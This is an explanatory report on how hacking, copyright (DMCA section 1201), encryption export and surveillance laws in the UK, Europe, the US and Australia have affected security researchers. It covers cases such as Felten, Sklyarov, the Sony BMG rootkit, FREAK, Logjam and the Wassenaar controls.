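Campaigners sometimes underestimate the government's worry. Police often identify an intruder before he has sold or published anything. At that stage the server's records may show only that someone got in without permission and looked around, which a researcher might also have done. A careful criminal could prepare a defence by keeping notes that resemble research and drafting a report to the owner that he never means to send. Threat intelligence cases are harder still to judge, because someone caught inside a criminal gang's server might be investigating the gang or working for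 it.

Industry representatives told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules and that none has reported difficulty in prosecuting criminals as a result. This is only mild evidence for a legal defense for researchers, because several of these protections are recent or narrow, and a prosecutor who drops a case because of a plausible research claim has little reason to announce it.

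Sources in The Record's report suggested another motive for the reform. They said officials had acknowledged in meetings that the Act was constraining the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's own security agency, and that the changes seemed designed mainly to fix this. The agency replied that its activities comply with the law. A summary of the National Security Bill by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) mentions new powers for law enforcement but does not mention researchers.

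In the summer of 2026, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the National Security Bill as "forthcoming". That bill is separate from the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which deals with organizations linked to foreign powers and became law within weeks of its introduction on June 9. The defense for researchers was left to the forthcoming bill, and its terms were known only from the leaked briefings.

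### The German draft and the laws in Belgium and Portugal

On November 4, 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft reform to protect security research. Access would no longer count as unauthorized if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the system's operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw. The draft would also have raised the penalties for serious cases of data theft. The governing coalition collapsed two days later, and the draft never reached a vote. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty while preventing abuse.

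Belgium has protected researchers since February 2023 and revised its rules in 2024 with a new cybersecurity law. In December 2025, Portugal added an article to its cybercrime law that exempts acts from punishment when they serve the public interest in cybersecurity. Neither country requires researchers to have a credential or the system owner's consent.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
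| Purpose | No fraudulent intent and no intent to harm | Only to find flaws that the researcher did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them |
| Limits on testing | Nothing beyond what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw | Nothing beyond what is necessary to detect the flaw; no disruption or damage, and no phishing, password theft, malware or attacks that overload a system |
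| Reporting | A short notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of discovery, and a full report within 72 hours | An immediate report to the owner, to anyone responsible for personal data involved, and to the national cybersecurity center |
| Publication and data | No publication without the center's agreement | Data stays confidential, and the researcher deletes it within 10 days of the repair |
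| Money | A demand for payment can be evidence of fraudulent intent | No economic benefit beyond normal professional pay |

The reporting duties partly address the British worry about impostors. A Belgian court can check whether an intruder reported his findings within 24 hours, whereas under the German draft a court would have had to decide whether he meant to report them. A thief could still copy the data first and report the flaw afterwards, but the copying would go beyond what was necessary, and the owner would know from the report where to look for evidence of it. An intruder's intentions still matter if the police catch him before the 24 hours are up.

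The Belgian rule on verification also avoids the main defect of the British proposal. Belgium lets a researcher who finds what looks like an exposed database open only as much of it as is needed to confirm the exposure.

These laws still exclude much useful work. A Belgian researcher who discovers the same flaw in 500 companies has a day to notify all of them. If an owner ignores the report, the researcher can't warn the public unless the national center agrees. In Portugal, it's unclear whether rewards from companies count as "normal" pay for an independent tester who lives on them. Neither country's law suits threat intelligence, since a researcher who enters a criminal's server would have to tell the criminal. CyberUp wants to protect that work in Britain, but a spokesperson quoted in SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026) urged the government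 to follow Portugal's example.

One country's protections also do not apply under another country's law. Section 1 applies to access from abroad if the target computer is in Britain. A researcher in Ghent who finds a flaw in a London hospital's website could meet every Belgian condition and still commit a British offense, and her report to the hospital could be evidence of it.

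## What did the US ban on breaking digital locks do to research and competition?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, can make it illegal for a researcher to examine the software in a machine she has bought, whereas hacking laws mostly concern access to other people's computers. Companies have used Section 1201 to threaten people who found flaws in their products and to sue rivals who sold compatible parts. The rivals won the two best-known suits on appeal. Since 2015 an exemption has protected a growing share of security research, but it doesn't let researchers distribute the tools they use.

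### One ban on acts, another on tools

Congress passed section 1201 to carry out two international copyright treaties and to reassure publishers who feared that anything they released online would be copied without limit. The section prohibits breaking a digital lock and separately prohibits supplying the means to break one (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*).

The ban on acts prohibits anyone from circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention means bypassing, removing or disabling the measure, or decrypting the work, without the copyright owner's authority. Even a weak lock can qualify as "effective", because the measure only has to require, in normal operation, a key, a password or some other authorized process to get at the work.

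The ban on tools applies to anyone who makes, imports or supplies a product or service that meets any one of these tests:

- its main purpose is circumvention
- it has little commercially significant use apart from circumvention
- its supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention

Some locks stop people who already have access to a work from copying it. The Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, explains that supplying a tool to break such a lock is illegal but breaking it is not. Whether the copying itself is legal depends on ordinary copyright law.

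Section 1201 applies to a researcher's own devices because software is a copyrighted work. A person who buys an insulin pump owns the pump but not the copyright in its program, so permission to bypass a digital lock on the program has to come from the copyright owner. A researcher who gets past encryption to read her own pump's program and check whether a stranger could change the dose by radio may have broken the law, even if she never touched anyone else's computer or sold a copy of the program.

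She also cannot rely on fair use, the rule that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, such as for research. Writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, Pillard (2024) explained in *Matthew Green v. DOJ* that fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, and that breaking a digital lock is a separate violation.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses, or instead for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention or per device. For a researcher who unlocks one pump, the $2,500 maximum is less than the $5,000 legal fee in the earlier worked example. Supplying tools is much riskier, because if a court counted each of 10,000 copies of a program separately, it would award between $2 million and $25 million. Criminal penalties, which reach five years in prison for a first offense, apply only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private gain.

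### Exceptions with awkward conditions

Congress wrote several exceptions into section 1201, and a committee report reproduced by Digital Law Online said the law should not chill encryption research. But the exceptions came with conditions that made them hard for testers to use.

The exception for reverse engineering lets someone with a lawful copy of a program break a lock for the sole purpose of learning how to make another program work with it. The researcher with the insulin pump isn't writing a compatible program, so the exception doesn't help her. Even people who do want compatibility have had trouble knowing what it allows. In the 2012 and 2015 rulemakings, the Copyright Office said that consumers could not use the exception to run compatibility tools made by someone else, but it reversed that position in 2017, according to Project DISCO's *Interoperability and the Copyright Office’s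 Section 1201 Report*.

The exception for encryption research covers the study of flaws in encryption that protects copyrighted works. The researcher must obtain her copy lawfully and make a good-faith effort to get authorization before she starts. She can proceed without it, but asking alerts a company that may prefer to stop her. A court also considers whether she is studying, working or trained in the field, whether she told the copyright owner about her findings, and whether she published them in a way that advances knowledge or in a way that helps people infringe. She can't know before she publishes how a court will judge her publication.

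Congress also ordered a report, due within a year, on how this exception was working. But the ban on the act of breaking a lock didn't take effect until two years after the law passed, so the U.S. Copyright Office said it was too early to draw any conclusions.

The exception for security testing requires authorization from the owner or operator of the computer. Rapid7's *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017) overstates this condition by describing it as permission from the owner of the software. A researcher who bought the pump could arguably authorize herself. But a court would also consider whether she used her findings solely to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer, so a public warning to other patients might count against her.

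Both research exceptions also exclude conduct that violates any other law, including the CFAA, so a tester who was unsure what the CFAA prohibited could not be sure the exceptions applied.

The exception for encryption research lets researchers build tools for breaking digital locks and share them with collaborators or with people checking their results. The exception for security testing also lets testers make and distribute tools, but only "provided such technological means does not otherwise violate" the ban on tools. That condition nearly cancels the permission, since a tool that didn't violate the ban needed no exception.

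### Felten, Sklyarov and the Sony BMG discs

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group, invited the public to try to defeat several technologies for protecting music, including watermarks, which are signals hidden in a recording that a player can detect. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and Xerox removed the watermarks. In 2001, when they were about to present their results at a conference, SDMI representatives sent them a letter threatening liability under the DMCA, and also sent it to their employers and the conference's organizers.

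The researchers withdrew the paper. They published part of the work at a later conference, but only after filing a lawsuit, and SDMI eventually dropped the threat. EFF's *Unintended Consequences*, a collection of cases in which companies and prosecutors invoked section 1201, reports that at least one member of the team gave up research in the field. EFF represented the researchers and has campaigned against the law, so its account is partisan.

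SDMI's legal position was doubtful, because it had invited the attack and a scientific paper is not obviously a circumvention "technology" or "device". But the researchers were also at legal risk, because the encryption exception covers only the scrambling and descrambling of information, and a watermark leaves the music unscrambled.

In July 2001, at Adobe's prompting, federal agents arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after he spoke about e-book security at the Defcon conference. He had worked on a program, sold online by his employer, ElcomSoft, that converted Adobe's locked e-books into ordinary PDF files. He spent several weeks in jail and could not leave the United States for five months. Prosecutors then let him go home and pursued ElcomSoft, which a jury acquitted in December 2002.

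The charges concerned a commercial product, not the talk, although EFF describes the case as an attack on research. A program that removes the locks from e-books is close to what Congress meant to prohibit, even if many of its buyers only wanted to read their own books on another device. The arrest still frightened researchers. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, found a major flaw in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting video, and decided not to publish the details because he often traveled to the United States.

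The clearest harm to the public came in 2005. The record company Sony BMG had put copy-protection software on dozens of music CDs. Some of it was a rootkit, a program that hides itself inside an operating system, and other malicious software could hide in the same place. J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, found security flaws in the software but waited several weeks to publish while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA. During that time, people kept playing the discs in their computers. Another researcher, who apparently didn't know about the legal risk, then publicized the problem.

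Halderman had reason to be careful. Two years earlier, SunnComm had threatened to sue him for pointing out that holding down the shift key defeated its copy-protection system, though it soon backed down. Getting legal advice about the Sony BMG discs took weeks. The delay in informing the public was only weeks because someone else published the flaws. If nobody else had noticed them, or if Halderman's lawyers had told him to drop the project, they could have remained secret for much longer.

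Companies also invoked the DMCA over flaws that had little to do with copying. In July 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened the research group SNOsoft for releasing software demonstrating security holes in HP's Tru64 operating system. HP had a fair complaint, because working attack software can help intruders. But according to EFF, HP had known about the holes for some time without fixing them, and it withdrew the threat after it drew press attention.

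None of these episodes ended in a judgment against a security researcher. But no court ruled on which of the threats were baseless, so other companies could make the same threats.

### Toner cartridges and garage doors

Many products work only with approved parts because a program checks for them. Section 1201 let manufacturers argue that anyone who bypassed the check had broken a lock on a copyrighted work.

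Lexmark, a printer company, put a chip on its toner cartridges, and its printers wouldn't run without the right code from the chip. Static Control Components sold chips that supplied the code, so other companies could refill used cartridges and resell them. Lexmark sued under the tool ban, and in early 2003 a federal court in Kentucky ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips.

In October 2004 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, overturned the order. Anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read its program from the printer's memory without passing the check. The check controlled whether the printer would run, but it didn't control access to the program, so it wasn't the kind of lock that section 1201 protects. By then Static Control had spent about twenty months under the order, which a smaller company might not have survived. Under the court's reasoning, other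 manufacturers could also strengthen their claims by encrypting their programs.

In the second case, Chamberlain sued Skylink for selling a universal remote that worked with Chamberlain's garage door openers, whose own remotes sent a different code each time. Chamberlain claimed that Skylink's remote circumvented a lock on the software inside the opener. In 2004 the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink on broader grounds than the Sixth Circuit would use two months later. It held that section 1201 prohibits circumvention only if it is reasonably related to a use that copyright law lets the copyright owner forbid, and homeowners don't infringe copyright by opening their own garage doors.

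The ruling against Chamberlain could also have solved much of the researchers' problem. Under this interpretation, reading the program in one's own insulin pump to look for flaws would often be legal, because doing so often infringes no copyright. But no other federal appeals court has adopted it, as Pillard noted, and the Ninth Circuit, home to many large software companies, rejected it in 2010.

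### An exemption every three years

Congress also created a way to adjust the ban on acts without passing a new law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, decides which groups of users the ban is harming and exempts them until the next round. The first round ended in 2000.

In practice, the burden of proof falls on the people who want an exemption. The Librarian of Congress can grant one only after finding that the ban is hindering lawful uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to within three years. If the evidence is too weak, the ban stays in force, even if copyright owners haven't shown that an exemption would lead to piracy. This is awkward for security researchers because, to show that the ban is blocking useful work, they have to describe flaws they haven't been free to look for or admit that they have already looked for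 them.

In 2003 researchers asked for an exemption from the ban to study copy-protection software for security dangers, and the Copyright Office refused. It granted one in 2006, after the Sony BMG rootkit had provided evidence of such dangers. That exemption covered only compact discs, so in 2009 Halderman had to apply again to study the locks on video games.

In October 2015, the US granted a general exemption for good-faith security research, which let researchers break locks without the copyright owner's permission. According to CyberScoop, it covered cars, smart TVs and medical devices. For most devices, it took effect a year late, a third of the way through its term. It also protected only researchers who broke no other law. Rapid7's *Thawing Out the Chilling Effect Of DMCA Section 1201* (2021) criticized this condition because a researcher could lose protection by violating an electrical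 code or China's rules on reporting software flaws.

Rapid7 had helped win the exemption and kept lobbying to widen it. In 2018 the Copyright Office extended it to many more kinds of device and agreed that researchers should not be liable for what other people do with their results. In 2021, with support from the Departments of Justice and Commerce, the Copyright Office replaced the condition about other laws with a warning that they still apply. Researchers must still have lawfully acquired the device or have the agreement of the system's owner or operator to the test.

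Renewal has become easier too. Before 2018, supporters of an expiring exemption had to make their case from scratch. Now they can file a short petition, and the exemption normally continues if nobody raises a meaningful objection. Michael Weinberg, who runs a center for innovation law at New York University, used this procedure for an exemption that lets people bypass locks on 3D printers to use other companies' printing materials, much as Static Control's customers had done with toner. Weinberg reported in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) that no one opposed him. He wrote in October, when the Copyright Office announced that it intended to renew all but one of the current exemptions. New kinds of research still need a full application, and in 2024 the Office turned down one for AI "trustworthiness" research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research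 Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

None of these exemptions covers tools, because Congress gave the Librarian power only over the ban on acts. Under Section 1201, an exemption can't be used as a defense to a claim under the other bans. The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) noted that, as a result, distributing a tool seemed to be illegal even if the act it was used for was legal.

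A researcher may therefore unlock her own insulin pump, but she takes a legal risk if she gives her unlocking program to a hospital that wants to check its pumps or to another team that wants to repeat her test. The word "manufacture" in the ban could also cover a program she writes only for herself, although the phrase "or otherwise traffic in" suggests that Congress was thinking of suppliers. Researchers who can't build their own tools benefit less from the exemption.

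There is good reason to treat tools more strictly than individual acts of breaking a lock. A program that a researcher posts online can open millions of copies for people with no interest in research, rather than just the one copy she is studying, and neither she nor a court can get it back. But letting testers share tools with each other would be less dangerous than letting them publish, and the statute already allows such sharing for encryption researchers. In 2017 the Copyright Office recommended that Congress let the Librarian authorize third parties to assist people who have an exemption, but Section 1201 still has no general provision for this.

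### The defense of section 1201

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study* (2017) was its first comprehensive review of how the law was working. It concluded that the overall structure of section 1201 was sound, but advised Congress to widen the permanent exceptions for security testing and encryption research. Congress has not changed the conditions of those exceptions.

Rights holders argue that the locks make it worthwhile to sell works digitally. Readers and viewers normally pay for access, and a publisher has little reason to release a book electronically if the first buyer can unlock it for everyone else. The Association of American Publishers welcomed the 2024 ruling in *Green*, which accepted much of this argument. The court observed that billions of people can now stream films and music, as Congress had hoped in the 1990s. It also cited convictions, though clearly not of researchers,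 for selling counterfeit satellite TV cards and chips that let game consoles play pirated games.

It is harder to say how much section 1201 contributed to the growth in streaming. Convenience and low prices may have contributed more than the threat of lawsuits. EFF objected that the 2017 study cited no data showing that section 1201 had benefited creativity or the digital economy. The objection is fair, but EFF's own collection of cases doesn't measure the law's total harm either. Even without such data, the case for banning the sale of piracy tools is strong, but the case for banning a researcher from unlocking her own device is weaker.

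### The constitutional challenge

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had found flaws in car anti-theft systems and in Apple's iMessage. He considered both the permanent exception and the 2015 exemption too narrow, and said that fear of liability had kept him from investigating certain devices and from selling a book on getting around access controls. In 2016 he and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor, sued the government, arguing that section 1201 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2003 the publisher Wiley had dropped Huang's book on security flaws in the Xbox for fear of the DMCA.

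Green got most of what he needed without winning his case. The 2018 exemption covered his research, so he stopped challenging the ban on acts of circumvention as it applied to him. In 2021, after he had waited five years, the trial court found that his book was unlikely to violate the ban on tools, because it had real uses other than circumvention and he wasn't marketing it for circumvention.

Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people save and edit high-definition video streams, for example to show a commentator's blog beside a live debate. The device had to defeat HDCP, a digital lock on high-definition video. The courts found that it would "eviscerate virtually every single video content delivery protection system", and in December 2022 the appeals court refused to protect it. The ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, said the court had "reached the right decision".

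The plaintiffs then dropped their individual claims and asked the court to strike down section 1201 for everyone. On August 2, 2024, the appeals court refused. It compared circumvention to trespass. A trespass law may stop some protesters, but it regulates conduct rather than speech and applies whether or not the trespasser is trying to express something. To overturn such a law entirely, plaintiffs must show that its unconstitutional uses far outweigh its legitimate ones, and Green and Huang hadn't done so.

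They had also argued that the three-yearly process made the Librarian a censor, deciding in advance whose speech to allow. The court disagreed, and suggested that exemptions may discourage lawful activity less than fair use does. Someone who relies on fair use may not find out whether she was right until a trial, while a researcher whose project fits an exemption has the advantage of knowing beforehand.

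After the ruling, a researcher can still argue that section 1201 is unconstitutional as applied to her own work. The court also didn't decide whether the Federal Circuit was right in *Chamberlain* that circumvention must have some connection to infringement to violate section 1201, because Green and Huang hadn't asked it to adopt that reading.

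## What did encryption controls do to security and industry?

Encryption controls put people who test products at legal risk, as hacking and copyright laws do, but they also weakened the products themselves. In the 1990s, American companies that wanted to sell software abroad built in encryption that the US government could break, and remnants of that encryption still endangered websites in 2015. Governments have since tried other kinds of control, including a 2013 international agreement that restricted exports of hacking tools and a 2018 Australian law that lets police and intelligence agencies demand help with encrypted data from technology companies.

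### Encryption as a weapon

Until the 1970s, armed forces, diplomats and spies were the main users of encryption, and the US government kept it on the Munitions List, its register of military goods. Sending an encryption program abroad required a license from the State Department, and doing so without one could bring ten years in prison. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home.

The United States learned much of what it knew about its adversaries by intercepting their messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which did the intercepting, had a say in export licenses. Police relied on wiretaps. Diffie and Landau wrote in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that police and intelligence agencies expected to lose sources of information as commercial cryptography grew. Whitfield Diffie had helped cause this problem in the 1970s, when he and Martin Hellman of Stanford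 University invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key.

The controls soon affected researchers. An NSA employee unofficially told an engineering society that a conference talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers could violate export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The talk went ahead after the researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application.

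In 1994 the State Department decided that the engineer Philip Karn could freely export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had encryption programs printed in it. But it ruled that a floppy disk containing the same programs was a munition.

### How weak was export-grade encryption?

Export-grade encryption was encryption weak enough for the government to approve for sale abroad. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for certain ciphers if the key was no longer than 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and an attacker with no better method can try every possible value until one makes the message readable.

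A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tests a billion values a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same machine would need up to 2.3 years for a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's standard at the time. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all would take about 10^22 years, almost a trillion times the age of the universe.

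Few people had such a machine in the 1990s, but others could divide the work among slower ones. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that the government had considered export-grade ciphers weak enough for it to break but strong enough for everyday use.

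The rules also affected Americans, who were supposed to be exempt. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Getting the strong version took extra steps, so many Americans used the weak one.

Critics doubted that the controls kept strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. In *International Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) recalled that the government first said there were no foreign encryption products. After several studies found hundreds of them, it said they were no good, which Schneier called "nonsense". He was probably right that a hostile government or a drug cartel could find something adequate. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the controls probably kept much ordinary foreign traffic readable for years, which was useful to the NSA even if its most careful targets escaped.

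### *Bernstein* and the reforms

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that he was not free to teach his ideas, publish them or discuss them with other scientists.

In 1996, a federal trial court ruled that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech under the First Amendment. Later that year, it ruled that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. At about the same time, President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge a second set of rules.

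In May 1999 an appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority that the rules made scientists get a license before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The dissenting judge thought the rules restricted a product rather than speech, because he considered source code mainly a means of making a computer encrypt data.

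A few months later the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, and the government rewrote its rules before they did. In 2003 a judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit after the government said it didn't intend to enforce the remaining rules against research like Bernstein's.

By then the government had relaxed the controls in three steps:

- At the end of 1996 it allowed exports with 56-bit keys for two years, if the company promised to develop "key recovery", in which someone keeps a spare key that police can obtain.
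- In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let companies sell stronger ones to banks, insurers, health care providers and online merchants in 42 countries.
- In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review. Programmers could post open-source encryption online if they notified the government.

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the last step as the result of a long struggle with the government that the computer industry believed it had won. Bernstein, a mathematician, added to the pressure with his case, but companies that were losing foreign sales had more influence than he did.

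### FREAK and Logjam

After January 2000, American companies had little reason to sell export-grade encryption, but much of the web's software still supported it. Browsers and servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. At the start of a connection, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. In the 1990s, servers had to offer export-grade methods so that foreign browsers could connect securely, and many operators never switched them off.

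The two attacks that researchers published in 2015 exploited weak public keys, not 40-bit ciphers. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who works out the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. Export rules limited the product to 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. Factoring a number of that size is far quicker than trying 2^512 values one by one, which would be infeasible. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, after months of work. By 2015, doing so cost only around $100, according to Threatpost (2016).

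Karthikeyan Bhargavan and his team at the French research institute INRIA discovered the first attack, FREAK. Matthew Green, who later challenged section 1201 in court, coordinated further disclosure, according to a tracking site run by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). The attack has four steps:

1. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, intercepts the browser's list of methods and sends the server a request for export-grade RSA instead.
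2. The server still supports export-grade RSA, so it replies with a temporary 512-bit key.
3. The browser accepts the key, although it never asked for one, because of a bug that affected Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome.
4. The attacker, who has factored the key, can read the connection and change what it carries.

Factoring a key took hours, but many servers kept the same temporary key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could factor it in advance and use it against every visitor.

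According to DigiCert (2015), a company that sells website certificates, 36.7% of sites with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable on March 6, 2015, three days after the announcement. Among the million most popular sites, the share had fallen from 12.2% when the news broke to 9.5%. The NSA's and FBI's sites were also affected, including the page where the FBI takes confidential tips. These shares overstate the danger to any one visitor, since an attack also required the visitor to have a faulty browser and the attacker to have a position on the network.

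FREAK also made online voting vulnerable in the March 2015 election in New South Wales, Australia. The voting system relied on an outside server that supported export-grade RSA. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) explains that an attacker could have used that server to compromise the system. Researchers had announced FREAK less than two weeks before voting began.

Logjam, published in May 2015, attacked Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on a key in which both sides do arithmetic with a shared prime number. The export version limited the prime to 512 bits. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. The server's signed reply didn't indicate whether the prime belonged to an export-grade method or a normal one, so a browser that had asked for strong encryption accepted the weak prime.

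Most of the work in breaking an export-grade connection that uses a 512-bit prime depends only on the prime. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week on calculations for one such prime and could then break any connection that used it in about a minute. The paper reports that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, which exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular sites with encryption. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) found 1,045,456 mail servers that used 512-bit primes for export-grade connections, and only 12 that used another size.

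These options existed because of the export rules, but software makers and website operators had fifteen years to remove them. David Adrian, who worked on both attacks, told Threatpost that at first "we didn't think anyone supported export-grade crypto". Removing an old option brings in no money and may cut off a few customers with old machines, so companies tend to leave it in place. Repealing a design rule therefore doesn't fix the products built under it. Once the attacks were publicized, the fixes came fairly quickly, and by August 2016 the share of servers supporting export-grade RSA had dropped from 37% to single digits. There is no well-known case of criminals using either attack. *Mind the Gap*, a survey from July 2026, still checks websites for signs of both weaknesses.

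### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The next attempt to control exports targeted spyware. European companies were selling governments programs that could secretly take over a phone or computer, and some of those governments used them against dissidents. In Bahrain, for example, activists received emails carrying FinFisher, a program made by a British-German company. In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require export licenses for such tools. According to the law firm Steptoe, 41 countries coordinate their export controls through the arrangement. Each country then had to write the new controls into its own rules.

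They defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeats a device's protections. To meet the definition, it must also take or change data, or alter the way a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The agreement controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. It also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software, which includes technical know-how.

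A spyware company's control server clearly fits this description, but so does a lot of security testing. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an insulin pump and writes a short program to prove that a stranger could send the pump commands. Her program has to defeat the pump's protections and change how its software runs, so it counts as intrusion software. Commercial versions of Metasploit, a testing tool sold by Rapid7, generate and deliver such programs. If the researcher explains to a manufacturer in another country how her program works, she may be exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

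The US export rules did not cover published information, so a researcher who found a flaw could have described it publicly without a license but might have needed one to tell the manufacturer privately. Private disclosure gives a company time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the US version as a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on May 20, 2015. Companies would have needed a license to export to every destination except Canada, with few exceptions, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. US law also treats telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology as an export, even if both people work in the same American office. Google said it might need thousands of licenses to continue its security work. Steptoe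 warned that the burden on companies could be prohibitive.

Privacy International, which campaigns against government surveillance, supported the controls, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) said the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Tokyo in which researchers demonstrate flaws in phones so that manufacturers can fix them, blaming the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the controls.

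The United States never put the draft into force. Instead, it asked the other members to change the agreement and added security specialists to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up programs for reporting flaws at large companies. In December 2017, the members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" (exchanging information needed to deal with an attack) from the controls on technology. They also replaced the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software, which could describe many ordinary security products, with "command and control". The US adopted the narrower version in a rule that took effect in 2022.

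The European Union adopted the 2013 wording in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015), so European researchers had to work under it for several years.

The 2017 text protects a researcher who reports a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. It doesn't clearly protect her if she privately sends the details to a team abroad that wants to check her result. Section 1201 creates a similar problem for researchers who want to share their tools.

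The controls probably did little to stop spyware. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a general license to export its products, and revoked that license only in 2016, after a leak revealed the company's customers. The case for the controls is that Italy could revoke this permission only because it required a license in the first place.

### Australia's Assistance and Access Act

By the 2010s, messaging apps commonly used end-to-end encryption, so even the company running the app couldn't read the messages. Police with a warrant to intercept a suspect's messages could collect only scrambled data. The Australian government gave this as its reason for a bill that would require companies to help police, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 49, 2018–19*. Parliament passed the bill on its last sitting day of 2018.

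The Assistance and Access Act created three ways to ask for help. The numbers below come from the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026).

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it covers | Voluntary help | Help the company is already able to give | Help the company may first have to develop the ability to give |
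| Who issues it | Head of the agency | Head of the agency | Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval |
| Police use, 2023–24 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Police use, 2024–25 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

A company that refuses to obey a compulsory notice faces a fine of up to A$15.7 million, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Encryption Wars Continue as ASIO Demands Big Tech Unlock Private Messaging*. Whichever of the three powers an agency uses, it still needs a warrant to read anyone's messages.

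The Act also has limits that matter to security testers. An agency can't ask a company to leave a flaw unrepaired, so it can't tell a company to ignore a tester's report. It also can't ask for anything that creates a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as a weakness affecting a whole class of technology. A weakness that a company selectively introduces into technology connected with a particular person doesn't count as systemic.

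Much of the dispute over the Act is about that exception. If police want a suspect's messages, the company could send an altered version of its app to his phone alone. This would weaken only his phone, but the company would then have a tool that could be used against any other customer, and that a thief or another government might want. Whether building such a tool creates a systemic weakness depends on how one reads the definition.

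In a speech, Burgess (2024), the head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, argued for access to encrypted messages. He said that encryption damaged the agency's coverage in virtually all its priority counter-terrorism and counter-espionage cases, up from 97% of priority counter-terrorism cases in 2021. He described an Australian whom ASIO suspected of talking to supporters of Islamic State. Because the man's messages were encrypted, ASIO used surveillance and human sources to learn that extremists abroad had urged him to carry out an attack. Burgess argued that quick access to the messages could have saved lives if the man had been planning an attack. He added that encryption sometimes forces ASIO to use more invasive methods, such as searching a home.

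Burgess said he wanted more help from companies, not new laws or back doors. But he said this more than five years after the Act passed, which suggests that the Act had not given ASIO what it needed. Companies that cannot read their customers' messages have little to hand over unless they redesign their products.

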